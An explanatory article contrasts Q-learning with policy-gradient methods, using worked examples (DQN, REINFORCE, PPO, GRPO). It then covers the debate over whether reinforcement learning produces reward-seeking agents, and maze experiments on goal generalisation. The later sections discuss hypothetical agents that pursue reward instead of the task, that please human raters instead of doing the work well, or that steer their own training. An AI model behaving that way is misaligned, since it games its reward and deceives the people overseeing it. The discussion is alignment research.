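# Q-learning and policy-gradient learning: how the choice affects an AI system's behaviour, planning and interpretability

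## How Q-learning and policy gradients learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a numerical reward for its actions rather than with examples of correct behaviour. The system tries actions, and training changes it so that high rewards become more frequent. The two main families of methods are Q-learning and policy-gradient learning. Q-learning trains a forecast of the reward that each available action will lead to, and the system takes the action with the highest forecast. Policy-gradient learning adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely when it has turned out well. DeepMind's Atari-playing programs of the early 2010s used Q-learning. Language models are usually trained with policy gradients, partly because they already produce a probability for every possible next word. Two policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, dominate current training,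 according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

Q-learning and policy-gradient methods both train a network to get as much reward as possible, but they differ in what the network has to represent to do so. How much this difference affects the trained system's behaviour, planning and interpretability is an open question, and the arguments about it depend on details of the two update rules. A task with only two decisions is enough to show how both rules work.

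### A task with two decisions

A state is the situation in which an agent chooses, an action is one of its options there, and an episode is one run from start to finish. Suppose an agent starts in state A. It can go "left", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or "right", which gives no reward and leads to state B. In B it can go "up" for a reward of 3 or "down" for a reward of 0, and either action ends the episode.

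The return from a given moment is the total reward from then on, with a discount on rewards that come later. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, the episode "right, up" has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from state A, while "left" has a return of 1 and "right, down" has a return of 0. From state B, "up" has a return of 3 because the reward is immediate.

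A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, usually a set of probabilities. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it in a given state and then following a specified policy, so it can change when that policy changes. If the agent flips a coin in B, "right" in A has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, but if the agent always goes up in B, that rises to 2.7. A value function gives the expected return from a state before the agent chooses an action. For an agent that flips a coin everywhere, B has a value of 1.5, and A has a value of 1.175, halfway between the 1 for "left" and the 1.35 for "right".

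An action's optimal Q-value is its value if the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. In this task the optimal Q-values are 1 for "left", 2.7 for "right", 3 for "up" and 0 for "down". An agent that has these values can find the best action in each state by picking the one with the largest value, without reasoning further about the future. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give this as the reason for learning optimal Q-values.

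The same terms apply to language models. In the mapping by Yang and colleagues, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is a complete answer. The policy is the language model itself. The reward typically arrives only at the end, for instance as a mark for a correct final answer, and the discount factor is commonly 1, so a delayed reward keeps its full value. The environment adds no randomness, because the next state is always the current text plus the chosen token.

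### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a forecast Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. After each step the agent has seen a reward r and a next state s′, and the algorithm applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. The bracket is the target minus the current estimate Q(s, a), and the step size α sets how much of that difference the update removes. When the episode ends, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward r.

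Suppose every forecast starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent goes "right, up" in several consecutive episodes. On the first step of the first episode, the target for "right" is 0 + 0.9 × 0, so Q(A, right) stays at 0. The agent then goes up and receives 3, so Q(B, up) moves halfway from 0 to 3, reaching 1.5. In the second episode, the target for "right" is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and Q(A, right) moves halfway from 0 to 1.35.

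| After episode | Q(A, right) | Q(B, up) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 1.856 | 2.813 |
| Limit | 2.7 | 3 |

After n episodes Q(A, right) equals 2.7 × (1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ), which comes to 2.67 after ten.

Each of these updates moves the forecast for "right" towards a target that includes the agent's own forecast for B. Researchers call this bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the return the agent collected, which textbooks such as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* call the Monte Carlo method. Bootstrapping lets an agent learn before an episode is over, but early targets are wrong because they contain wrong forecasts, and information about a reward moves back slowly, one state per visit. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count this slowness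 as a drawback of one-step updates. A common remedy is an n-step target, which sums several real rewards before adding a forecast. With two steps, the target for "right" is 2.7 from the start, and Q(A, right) reaches 1.35 after one episode.

Because the target takes a maximum, the update uses the larger of the two forecasts in B whatever the agent does there. Suppose that in the second episode the agent goes right and then, to explore, goes down and gets a reward of 0. The target for "right" is still 0.9 × 1.5, and Q(A, right) still rises to 0.675. The forecast estimates what the agent could get with the best choices it has found so far. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, an agent can therefore behave entirely at random and still learn about the optimal policy.

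The agent needs some randomness in how it chooses actions. If it always takes the action with the highest forecast and happens to try "left" first, Q(A, left) rises to 0.5 while every other value stays at zero, so it goes left forever and never finds the reward of 3. The usual fix is an ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes its top-ranked action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

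Watkins and Dayan proved that the forecasts converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The constant step size of 0.5 above breaks the last condition, but the forecasts still converge in that example because the task has no randomness. The proof also assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Watkins had already shown that the forecasts may not converge correctly with other representations.

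A neural network is one of those other representations. It has far too few weights to store each forecast separately, so correcting one forecast shifts others, including those used in the next target. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how this can go wrong. If the highest forecast is for moving left, most of the new training data comes from the left-hand side of the game; if the highest forecast then switches to moving right, the data switches too, and the weights can get stuck or diverge. The paper's Deep Q-Network, or DQN, stored past steps in a memory and trained on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. The memory held the last million frames, and each update drew 32 steps from it. Training minimised the squared gap between forecast and target, keeping the weights in the target fixed during each round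 of optimisation. The 2015 version of DQN did this with a separate target network, a copy of the weights updated only at intervals.

The 2013 system used the same network and settings on seven Atari games, and outperformed all earlier approaches on six and a human expert on three. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the 2015 version used one set of settings on 49 games and performed about as well as a professional human tester.

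### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method changes a policy's parameters directly and doesn't need a forecast for each action. In the two-state task, the simplest such policy has one number, called a preference, for each action in each state. The softmax function turns the preferences in a state into probabilities by raising e to the power of each preference and dividing each result by their sum, so equal preferences give equal probabilities.

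The oldest of these methods, REINFORCE, lets the agent finish an episode and then applies this update for every action a that it took:

θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, R is the return from that action onwards, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and a high return produces a large step in that direction. For a softmax over preferences, the update raises the preference for the chosen action by α × R × (1 − its probability) and lowers the preference for each other action by α × R × (that action's probability).

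Take equal probabilities, a step size of 0.1, and the episode "right, up". The return from A is 2.7, so the preference for "right" rises by 0.1 × 2.7 × 0.5 = 0.135 and the preference for "left" falls by the same amount. The gap of 0.27 lifts the probability of "right" from 0.5 to about 0.567. In B the return is 3, the gap is 0.3, and the probability of "up" rises to about 0.574. (A strict treatment of the discounted task also discounts the weight of later states, which would multiply the update in B by 0.9 and give 0.567 there too. The standard form that Mnih and colleagues give in their 2016 paper has no such factor.)

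One episode has changed both decisions, whereas one episode of one-step Q-learning left the forecast for "right" at zero. REINFORCE uses the real return, without bootstrapping, but its updates are noisy. If the agent had gone left, its return of 1 would have raised the probability of "left" to 0.525, although "left" is the worse choice. If it had gone "right, down", the worst possible episode, the return of 0 would have changed nothing.

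The rule works because these errors cancel on average. Half of the episodes are "left" and change the gap between the preferences for "right" and "left" by −0.1; a quarter are "right, up" and change it by +0.27; a quarter are "right, down" and don't change it. The average change is +0.0175, which correctly favours "right" for an agent that still chooses between "up" and "down" with equal probability in B. Williams (1992) proved in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that, for a common step size, the average update of any REINFORCE algorithm is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. The agent therefore follows that gradient on average without computing it. In the example, though, each "right, up" episode moves the gap about fifteen times as far as the average update does, so the average effect only becomes visible after many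 episodes.

Changing the policy in A also changes how often the agent reaches B, but the gradient does not need a term for that change. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) showed this in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Their policy gradient theorem writes the gradient as a sum over states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. Within each state, the formula multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's Q-value. Because the formula contains no derivative of the visiting frequencies, an agent can estimate the gradient from the states it visits.

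An agent's behaviour can change more abruptly during training with Q-learning than with policy gradients. Suppose a Q-learning agent already has the correct forecast of 1 for "left" and then goes through the "right, up" episodes in the table. After the second of these episodes, its forecast for "right" is 0.675, so its greedy choice is still "left". After the third, the forecast for "right" is 1.35, and the greedy choice switches to "right". Sutton and colleagues regard such jumps as a key obstacle to proving that value-based methods converge, since an arbitrarily small change in a forecast can determine whether the agent takes an action at all. In a policy-gradient method, a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the action probabilities.

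Policy gradients can also learn to choose between actions at random, which is sometimes the best policy. Hugging Face's *The advantages and disadvantages of policy-gradient methods*, a page from an online course, describes a robot vacuum cleaner that can sense only the walls around it. Two places in the room look identical to the robot, but it should go left in one and right in the other. It gets stuck on one side of the room if it always makes the same choice, but it can get out by choosing at random. A greedy Q-learning agent can't represent this policy, and its only random moves are the ones it makes for exploration.

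### Baselines, advantages and critics

Much of the noise in REINFORCE comes from the fact that it measures returns against zero. In the two-state task no reward is negative, so every action that earns anything becomes more likely, good or bad. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the action:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

The natural baseline is the value of the state, which is the average return the agent gets from there. For the coin-flipping agent in A, that is 1.175. An episode of "left" now scores 1 − 1.175 = −0.175, so the probability of "left" goes down slightly. "Right, up" scores +1.525, and "right, down" scores −1.175 instead of 0. The average movement of the preference gap stays at +0.0175, because a baseline of this kind cancels out of the average, but the variance falls by about 60 per cent, from 0.0229 to 0.0091.

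The quantity R − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. For the coin-flipping agent, the true advantages in A are +0.175 for "right" and −0.175 for "left". In B they are +1.5 for "up" and −1.5 for "down". Advantages compare the actions available in a state, which is all a policy needs to improve, but they don't measure how good the state itself is.

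In all but the smallest tasks, state values are too hard to calculate by hand, so a second network, or a second output of the same network, learns to predict them. This network or output is called the critic, the policy is called the actor, and a method that trains both is called an actor-critic method. The critic only makes the policy's updates less noisy and does not choose actions.

A critic can also replace part of the return. The agent can then score "right" as soon as it reaches B. The score is the reward of 0, plus 0.9 times the critic's value for B, minus the critic's value for A. With a perfect critic this is 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.175 = +0.175 whether the agent goes on to pick "up" or "down", so the score at A has no noise. Real critics are imperfect, though, and a poor one makes the score systematically wrong. This is bootstrapping, used here in a policy-gradient method. The actor-critic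 system A3C, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses several real rewards and then the critic's forecast. It also adds a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, because policies otherwise tended to settle on one action too early.

Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2000 that plain REINFORCE learned much more slowly than value-based methods and had received relatively little attention. They thought fast learning required some use of a learned value function.

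### What PPO and GRPO add

A basic policy-gradient method uses a batch of experience for one update and then discards it, because its returns describe the old policy. Taking many steps on the same batch would save data, but a few lucky episodes can move the policy much too far. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO, which addresses this by limiting how much an update can gain from any one action.

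PPO compares the action's current probability with the probability it had when the agent collected the data. Call the ratio ρ, the estimated advantage Â and the permitted margin ε (no relation to the ε of exploration). The quantity that training tries to raise is the average of

min( ρ Â , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated interval. Suppose "right" had probability 0.5 at the time, has a positive advantage, and ε is 0.2. Raising its probability to 0.6 improves the objective. Raising it further gains nothing, and the incentive disappears. For an action with a negative advantage the incentive disappears below 0.4. The minimum keeps the correction working in the other direction: if earlier steps have made a good action less likely by mistake, the unclipped term applies and pulls its probability back up.

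*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out the steps in a full round of PPO. First, the agent collects experience with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates advantages using the critic. Finally, an inner loop improves the policy on the clipped objective while training the critic to match the observed values more closely.

For a large language model, the critic is often a second network of similar size, which takes considerable memory and computation. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the critic but keeps the clipping. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scorer gives each a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. In the two-state task, a group might consist of four episodes from A: "left" twice, "right, up" once and "right, down" once,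 with returns of 1, 1, 2.7 and 0. Their average is 1.175, which matches the value a perfect critic would give because this group is balanced. After division by the standard deviation of 0.97, the advantages are −0.18 for each "left", +1.57 for "right, up" and −1.21 for "right, down".

The example also shows a drawback of basic GRPO, which gives every action in an episode the same advantage. In the episode where the agent's real mistake was "down", "right" also gets an advantage of −1.21. Over many groups this evens out, as it does in REINFORCE. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to learning except through any separate penalty in the objective. For language models, this is usually a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement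 learning.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, covers the policy-gradient methods REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, as well as two newer ones, GSPO and CISPO.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

These methods also differ in which data they can learn from, a division that discussions of Q-learning and policy gradients often confuse with the first. An on-policy method learns from the behaviour of the policy it is currently improving. An off-policy method can also learn from another policy's data, such as that of an older version of the agent, a random explorer or a human player. Singh and colleagues, in a paper on the convergence of on-policy algorithms, distinguish the two by their updates: an off-policy algorithm may update its values using hypothetical actions, ones the agent did not take.

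The maximum in the Q-learning target refers to a next action that the agent need not have taken, which is why DQN can train on stored old experience. In its plain form, REINFORCE has to be on-policy, because its updates average to the gradient only if the current policy chose the actions. PPO relaxes this slightly by reusing each fresh batch for several update steps, and the ratio ρ measures how far the policy has moved since the batch was collected.

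Sarsa is value-based but not off-policy. Like Q-learning, it learns Q-values, and its agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value except when exploring. It differs from Q-learning only in the target, r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The name lists the parts of an update: state, action, reward, state, action.

This small change alters what the numbers mean. Suppose the agent goes "right, down" in the second episode of the Q-learning run, when Q(B, up) stood at 1.5. Q-learning raises Q(A, right) to 0.675. Sarsa uses the forecast for "down", which is 0, and leaves Q(A, right) at 0. Over many episodes, Sarsa's forecast for "right" approaches 2.7 times the probability that the agent goes up in B. If that probability is less than about 37 per cent, the forecast falls below 1 and Sarsa correctly ranks "left" first for an agent that behaves this way. Q-learning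 still ranks "right" first, because its forecasts are based on the agent taking the best actions from B onwards.

| | Value-based | Policy-based |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Sarsa | REINFORCE, A3C, PPO, GRPO |
| Off-policy | Q-learning, DQN | DDPG, SAC |

DDPG and SAC train a policy and a Q-function together and use each to improve the other. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a chapter on kinds of algorithms from a 2018 course, places them between policy optimisation and Q-learning. It describes policy optimisation as almost always on-policy and Q-learning as almost always off-policy. This is a fair account of practice, and it explains why the distinction between the two methods is easily confused with the one between on-policy and off-policy learning. The chapter says that policy optimisation is stable because it directly optimises what one wants, and that Q-learning uses data more efficiently when it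 works. This efficiency comes mostly from learning off-policy. Q-learning's instability also has mixed causes. The course refers to the "deadly triad" of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which together can make value learning fail.

DQN and PPO differ both in what the network learns and in the data it learns from, so a difference in their results could come from either. The 2016 experiments of Mnih and colleagues were better controlled than most. They ran one-step Q-learning, one-step Sarsa, n-step Q-learning and the actor-critic A3C in one framework, with many copies of the agent playing in parallel and no replay memory. All four learned to play Atari games, and A3C clearly outperformed the three value-based methods. The most informative comparison is between A3C and n-step Q-learning, because they use the same kind of multi-step return.

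The result was closer against the best versions of DQN. Across 57 games, a feedforward A3C agent averaged 497 per cent of the human score after four days of training on ordinary processors, while a DQN with an improved replay memory averaged 464 per cent after eight days on a graphics processor. The DQN had the higher median score, at 128 per cent compared with 117 per cent for A3C. Two agents with equal scores may still have learned different things.

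### Origins

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and published a convergence proof with Dayan in 1992. Williams's REINFORCE paper appeared in the same volume of the journal *Machine Learning* as that proof, though he had published parts of it in reports and conference papers since 1986. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", where the offset is the baseline and the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Rummery and Niranjan described Sarsa in 1994. Value-based methods had been dominant for about ten years when the policy gradient theorem appeared at the end of the 1990s, and DQN renewed their standing in 2013. PPO was introduced in 2017 and became one of the most popular on-policy methods. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's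 use of PPO in InstructGPT in 2022 was the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models.

### In what sense the choice is architectural

Q-learning and policy gradients can use almost the same network architecture, which in machine learning usually means the layers and the connections between them, although people often describe the choice between the two methods as a choice of architecture. The DQN of 2013 takes in four successive game frames, passes them through two convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and a layer of 256 units, and ends in one output per action. A3C typically used a convolutional network too, but ended in a softmax over the actions and a single output for the critic. The policy and the critic shared every layer before that.

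Q-learning and policy gradients differ in their learning rule, meaning the objective and the update by which reward changes the network, and therefore in what the network's outputs mean. A Q-network's outputs are estimates of future reward. If every output in a state is too high by 5, the agent still picks the same action, but the estimates are wrong and training will correct them. Adding 5 to every output of a policy network has no effect, because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so training does not correct the shift.

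In the two-state task, a fully trained Q-network gives left and right values of 1 and 2.7 in state A, and 3 and 0 in state B. A fully trained policy network gives them probabilities close to 0 and 1 in A, and close to 1 and 0 in B. The two agents behave identically, but the policy's probabilities do not show that going right in A leads to a reward of 3, or that going left there would have given any reward. If the policy network has a critic, the critic outputs 2.7 for A and 3 for B, which also leaves out the reward of 1 for going left in A.

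## Does the learning rule shape what an agent aims at?

Researchers disagree about how much the learning rule matters. Some think that in situations unlike those in training, a network trained to forecast reward will aim at different things from one trained only to adjust its action probabilities. Others think the data, the reward and the starting model matter more. Still others think the two rules are nearly the same, because their updates almost coincide under certain conditions.

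### Reward as a multiplier

The argument that the learning rule shapes an agent's aims starts with policy gradients. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued against the common expectation in AI safety that reinforcement learning will produce capable agents whose main goal is reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

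Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might be that the pizza shop is nearby, or that a hungry person with a slice in front of them should lift it to their mouth. Reward strengthens these thoughts even though they aren't about reward, so the person gets better at obtaining pizza without coming to care about reward itself. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought. Turner accepts that this is one way to become a reward optimizer, but he sees no reason to expect it by default.

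The REINFORCE update has the same structure, because the return only scales the change in the parameters. In the two-state task, a return of 3 for "up" widened the gap between the two preferences by 0.3, and a return of 6 would have widened it by 0.6. Subtracting a baseline can make the multiplier negative, which reverses the change. The policy never has to compute the return, and usually doesn't receive it as an input.

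Turner concludes that trained agents probably won't value reward for its own sake, and that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of updates than as a statement of what is good. He thought the choice of algorithm "might matter" for the conclusion about what agents value, but not for the one about what reward is, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates. In a November 2022 revision to the essay, he withdrew his statement that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, because it isn't true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In September 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

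A model-free method learns without a model that predicts which state will follow an action. Q-learning is also model-free, but it isn't a policy-gradient method, so the 2023 note leaves it out.

### What changes for a Q-learner

A Q-learner takes the action with the highest forecast, which looks much closer to seeking reward than anything in the REINFORCE update. Turner's example of a method that would force an agent to pursue reward is value iteration, a relative of Q-learning that repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states before it. If a drug on the other side of the world brings an enormous reward, enough of these steps will carry its value back to the agent's current state, and the best policy will be to travel there and take the drug.

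Turner replies that real agents don't meet the conditions of convergence proofs such as Watkins and Dayan's. These proofs assume that the agent tries every action infinitely many times, but an agent in the real world that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself. This is a good objection to relying on the proofs, but a Q-learner still chooses actions by comparing forecasts of reward, which a policy network doesn't have to do.

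Arguments about this difference often conflate three claims. The weakest is that the network represents expected reward. A stronger claim is that the agent uses that prediction to choose its actions. The strongest is that the agent would pursue reward itself in a new situation, even at the expense of the task. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer concerns only the strongest claim, and he notes that an agent could meet the definition without explicitly representing reward.

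Suppose an agent has learned in a world where eating pizza brings a reward of 1. It then encounters a slice of pizza that no longer brings any reward and an unfamiliar button that brings a reward of 1. A Q-network forecasts about 1 for eating the pizza, because that was correct in training. Its forecast for the button depends on how the network happens to generalise, and might be, say, 0.1. Both forecasts of expected reward are now wrong, but the agent still chooses by them, so it eats the pizza, whereas a reward optimizer would press the button. A policy network with a strong tendency to eat pizza would also eat it, but without forecasting reward.

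Different training could change the result. If the Q-learner had met many buttons that brought reward, and had learned to recognise pizza that brought none, it might forecast reward correctly at the new table and so press the button. A policy-gradient agent with the same history could learn to press it too. Whether either agent pursues reward in the new situation depends on how its training generalises, which the formula for choosing an action doesn't determine.

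The two agents also behave differently from each other if they keep learning at the table. With a step size of 0.5, four bites of unrewarded pizza lower the Q-learner's forecast for eating from 1 to 0.0625. That is below its forecast of 0.1 for pressing the button, so it presses the button. With plain REINFORCE, each bite gives a return of zero, so the policy doesn't change until the agent happens to press the button. With a critic that still expects a reward of 1, each bite scores −1 and eating becomes less likely. The training process can move all these learners towards pressing the button.

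Freezing the weights lets us study the network separately from the training process. If we stop all updates to the two fully trained agents from the two-state task and set every reward to zero, both still go right and then up, as long as nothing in the input shows the change. The Q-network still outputs 2.7 for "right" and 3 for "up", so it represents the reward it was trained to predict and chooses actions by that prediction, but it receives no reward. Both agents also keep going up if the reward of 3 is moved from "up" to "down", so the frozen Q-learner misses a reward that is one action away.

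Despite its opposite title, the essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* agrees with Turner's claims. It restates them more narrowly as the claim that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximise the reward function when it is run. The frozen network is a clear example, and it shows that the narrower claim holds for Q-learning too. One reply to Turner's essay suggests distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the learned policy's, and not talking about what "the agent" optimises, since that could mean either.

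Policy-gradient training can also produce a network that represents expected reward, because the policy often shares most of its layers with a critic trained to predict it. The one definite difference between a plain Q-learner and a plain policy-gradient agent is that the Q-learner chooses actions using its reward predictions. Their hidden layers may also differ.

### Objections to Turner's argument

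In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano objected that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. If a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to do better than one of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

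Christiano replied that Turner's answer only works if the reward matches the task perfectly, which is an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings. Such a model could almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out what would please the rater than by doing the task well, so training would repeatedly favour the first strategy. Steven Byrnes replied that other pressures in training can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward. I think Turner's answer is strong when the reward always matches the task during training, but much weaker when every episode contains a small mismatch.

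Christiano's argument also applies more directly to policy gradients than to Q-learning. He wrote that deep reinforcement learning uses gradient descent to find policies with high reward, and Turner replied that this describes plain policy gradients but not DQN. DQN's updates make its predictions of future reward more accurate, which can happen without the agent earning more reward. Q-learning therefore selects for reward less directly than policy gradients do, even though its outputs are predictions of reward.

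Researchers also disagreed about exploration. Byrnes described an agent that has come to want the task done and understands its own training. It might avoid situations that would reward it for something other than the task, because the experience would change what it wants, much as a person might avoid an addictive drug. Daniel Filan doubted a similar account of Turner's because a complicated environment rewards trying new things, and this habit would lead the agent into the situations it was supposed to avoid.

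The learning rule has some effect on what an agent aims at. On-policy training can't directly reinforce an action that the agent never takes, whereas a Q-learner may learn of a new reward from another agent's data or from its own ε-greedy exploration. Random moves rarely lead far, though. With four actions and ε at 0.1, the chance of making ten particular exploratory moves in a row is 0.025¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁶. So a Q-learner may be no more likely than a policy-gradient agent to discover a distant reward, unless another agent's data include it.

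Wei Dai imagined a curious agent that receives its reward as an input. The agent notices that its behaviour affects this number and considers trying to increase it. Dai argued that even if it decides not to, a small change to its weights would reverse the decision and raise future reward, so training should favour that change. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, answered that policy gradients don't look ahead like this, and that there is no gradient towards a choice the agent never tries. Matthew Gray thought such a gradient did exist.

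A small calculation shows what Gray and Pope each have right. Suppose an agent presses a reward button with probability 0.01 and otherwise does its task for a reward of 1, and a single weight sets its preference for pressing. With a step size of 0.1, each completed task lowers that weight by 0.001. If the button gives a reward of 2, each press raises the weight by 0.198. The average change is about +0.001 per episode, so the gradient does point towards the button, as Gray said. But only presses raise the weight, and 100 episodes have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Until the first press, every update lowers the weight, which supports Pope. Turner added that simpler habits may already earn the reward, so that seeking reward directly would add little. He did accept Dai's point that the essay had been too dismissive of the hypothesis, and softened its wording.

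Language models weaken Turner's case further. In his essay, he asks why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. A model trained on large amounts of text about reinforcement learning may well think about reward before it receives any. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had missed this, and that training on human feedback may reinforce such thoughts. The difference comes from the starting model, since the policy-gradient rule is unchanged.

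Agents that plan are a harder case for Turner. Jacob Cannell argued that an agent able to predict how its training will change it can also predict reward, and that any sensible agent with a model of the world would go for the larger reward. In an answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd wrote that people use models of the world for important decisions. He expects the reinforcement-learning systems that most deserve concern to optimise reward even more than people do, unless their designers take great care to prevent it. Turner agrees about some planners. He describes AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches for the actions with the highest expected reward, as explicitly a reward maximiser, but doubts that real systems approach it. A plain Q-learner compares stored forecasts without searching through future states, so the objection about planning doesn't show that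 Q-learning produces reward optimisers.

### The case for the rest of training

The strongest evidence that other parts of training shape an agent's aims comes from experiments in which agents trained with the same learning rule end up with different aims. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents with PPO and tested what each one pursued when given a choice it had never faced.

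The agents moved through randomly generated mazes on an 8 × 8 grid, which they saw as images. Each maze had a goal object with a colour (red, blue or black) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.1. Some agents were trained to reach only one kind of object, while others had a second stage of training with a different goal. In some versions the maze also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

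Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, which included objects in a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals. The agents chose fairly consistently, even though training had not determined what they should do with most of these choices. The researchers fitted a score for each object, separately for each agent, on three quarters of the pairs. They then used the scores to predict the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs and were correct for 89.7 per cent of them, excluding near-ties.

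Some features of the goal influenced these choices much more than others. Shape generally had more influence than colour. The cross had the most, and black, also the wall colour, had the least. An agent trained to reach red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained to reach red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The two agents differed only in the shape of the goal, with the same learning rule, network design and reward.

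After a second stage of training, agents also still valued features of their first goal, even when those features played no part in the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature that appeared with it. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond could therefore end up with different preferences from one trained on the same goals in reverse order.

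Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients to predict such preferences from an agent's training history alone. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables, one for each colour or shape. These variables determine a value v for each object, and the probability of going to a lone object is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). The model simulates training by adjusting the variables to make going to the goal more likely, with an added term that keeps that probability below 1. A table of fitted numbers, the saliency matrix, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The model has 57 fitted numbers in total, shared by all 298 agents.

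The fitted matrix reproduces the contrast between crosses and diamonds. If the variables start at zero and training runs to convergence, about 67 per cent of a red cross's value comes from its shape and 33 per cent from its colour. For a red diamond, 44 per cent comes from shape and 56 per cent from colour.

The model picked the object that an agent preferred in 87.7 per cent of cases, again without near-ties. When Brown and Young removed the "neither" outcome and rescaled the other two, the figure was 79.0 per cent. They also measured the gap between predicted and observed probabilities, where lower is better, and compared the model with simpler ones:

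| Prediction method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting on single-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, so an agent's earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages makes them only slightly worse across all agents, even though order has strong effects in particular cases. No model that adds up separate values for colour and shape could get the error on all agents below 0.125, so latent policy gradients comes close to the best result a model of this kind can achieve.

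Brown and Young trained every agent with PPO and the same type of convolutional network, using one random seed for each training history. They did not compare learning rules, though they name DQN as a priority for future work. Their results show that the goal object and the training history can change what an agent aims at while the rule stays the same, but can't show that changing the rule would have a smaller effect. They attribute the agents' preference for shape to the convolutional network. If they are right, a Q-learner with the same network might share that preference, but they did not test one.

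### An experiment that changes only the rule

A direct test would train the same network on the same data and reward, once with Q-learning and once with policy gradients, and compare the agents' choices in new situations. Brown and Young's mazes would suit this test well. Their network's convolutional layers follow the 2015 DQN, and it has one output for each of the four moves and one for the critic. A Q-learning version could drop the critic output, keep the rest of the network, and train the four move outputs to predict future reward.

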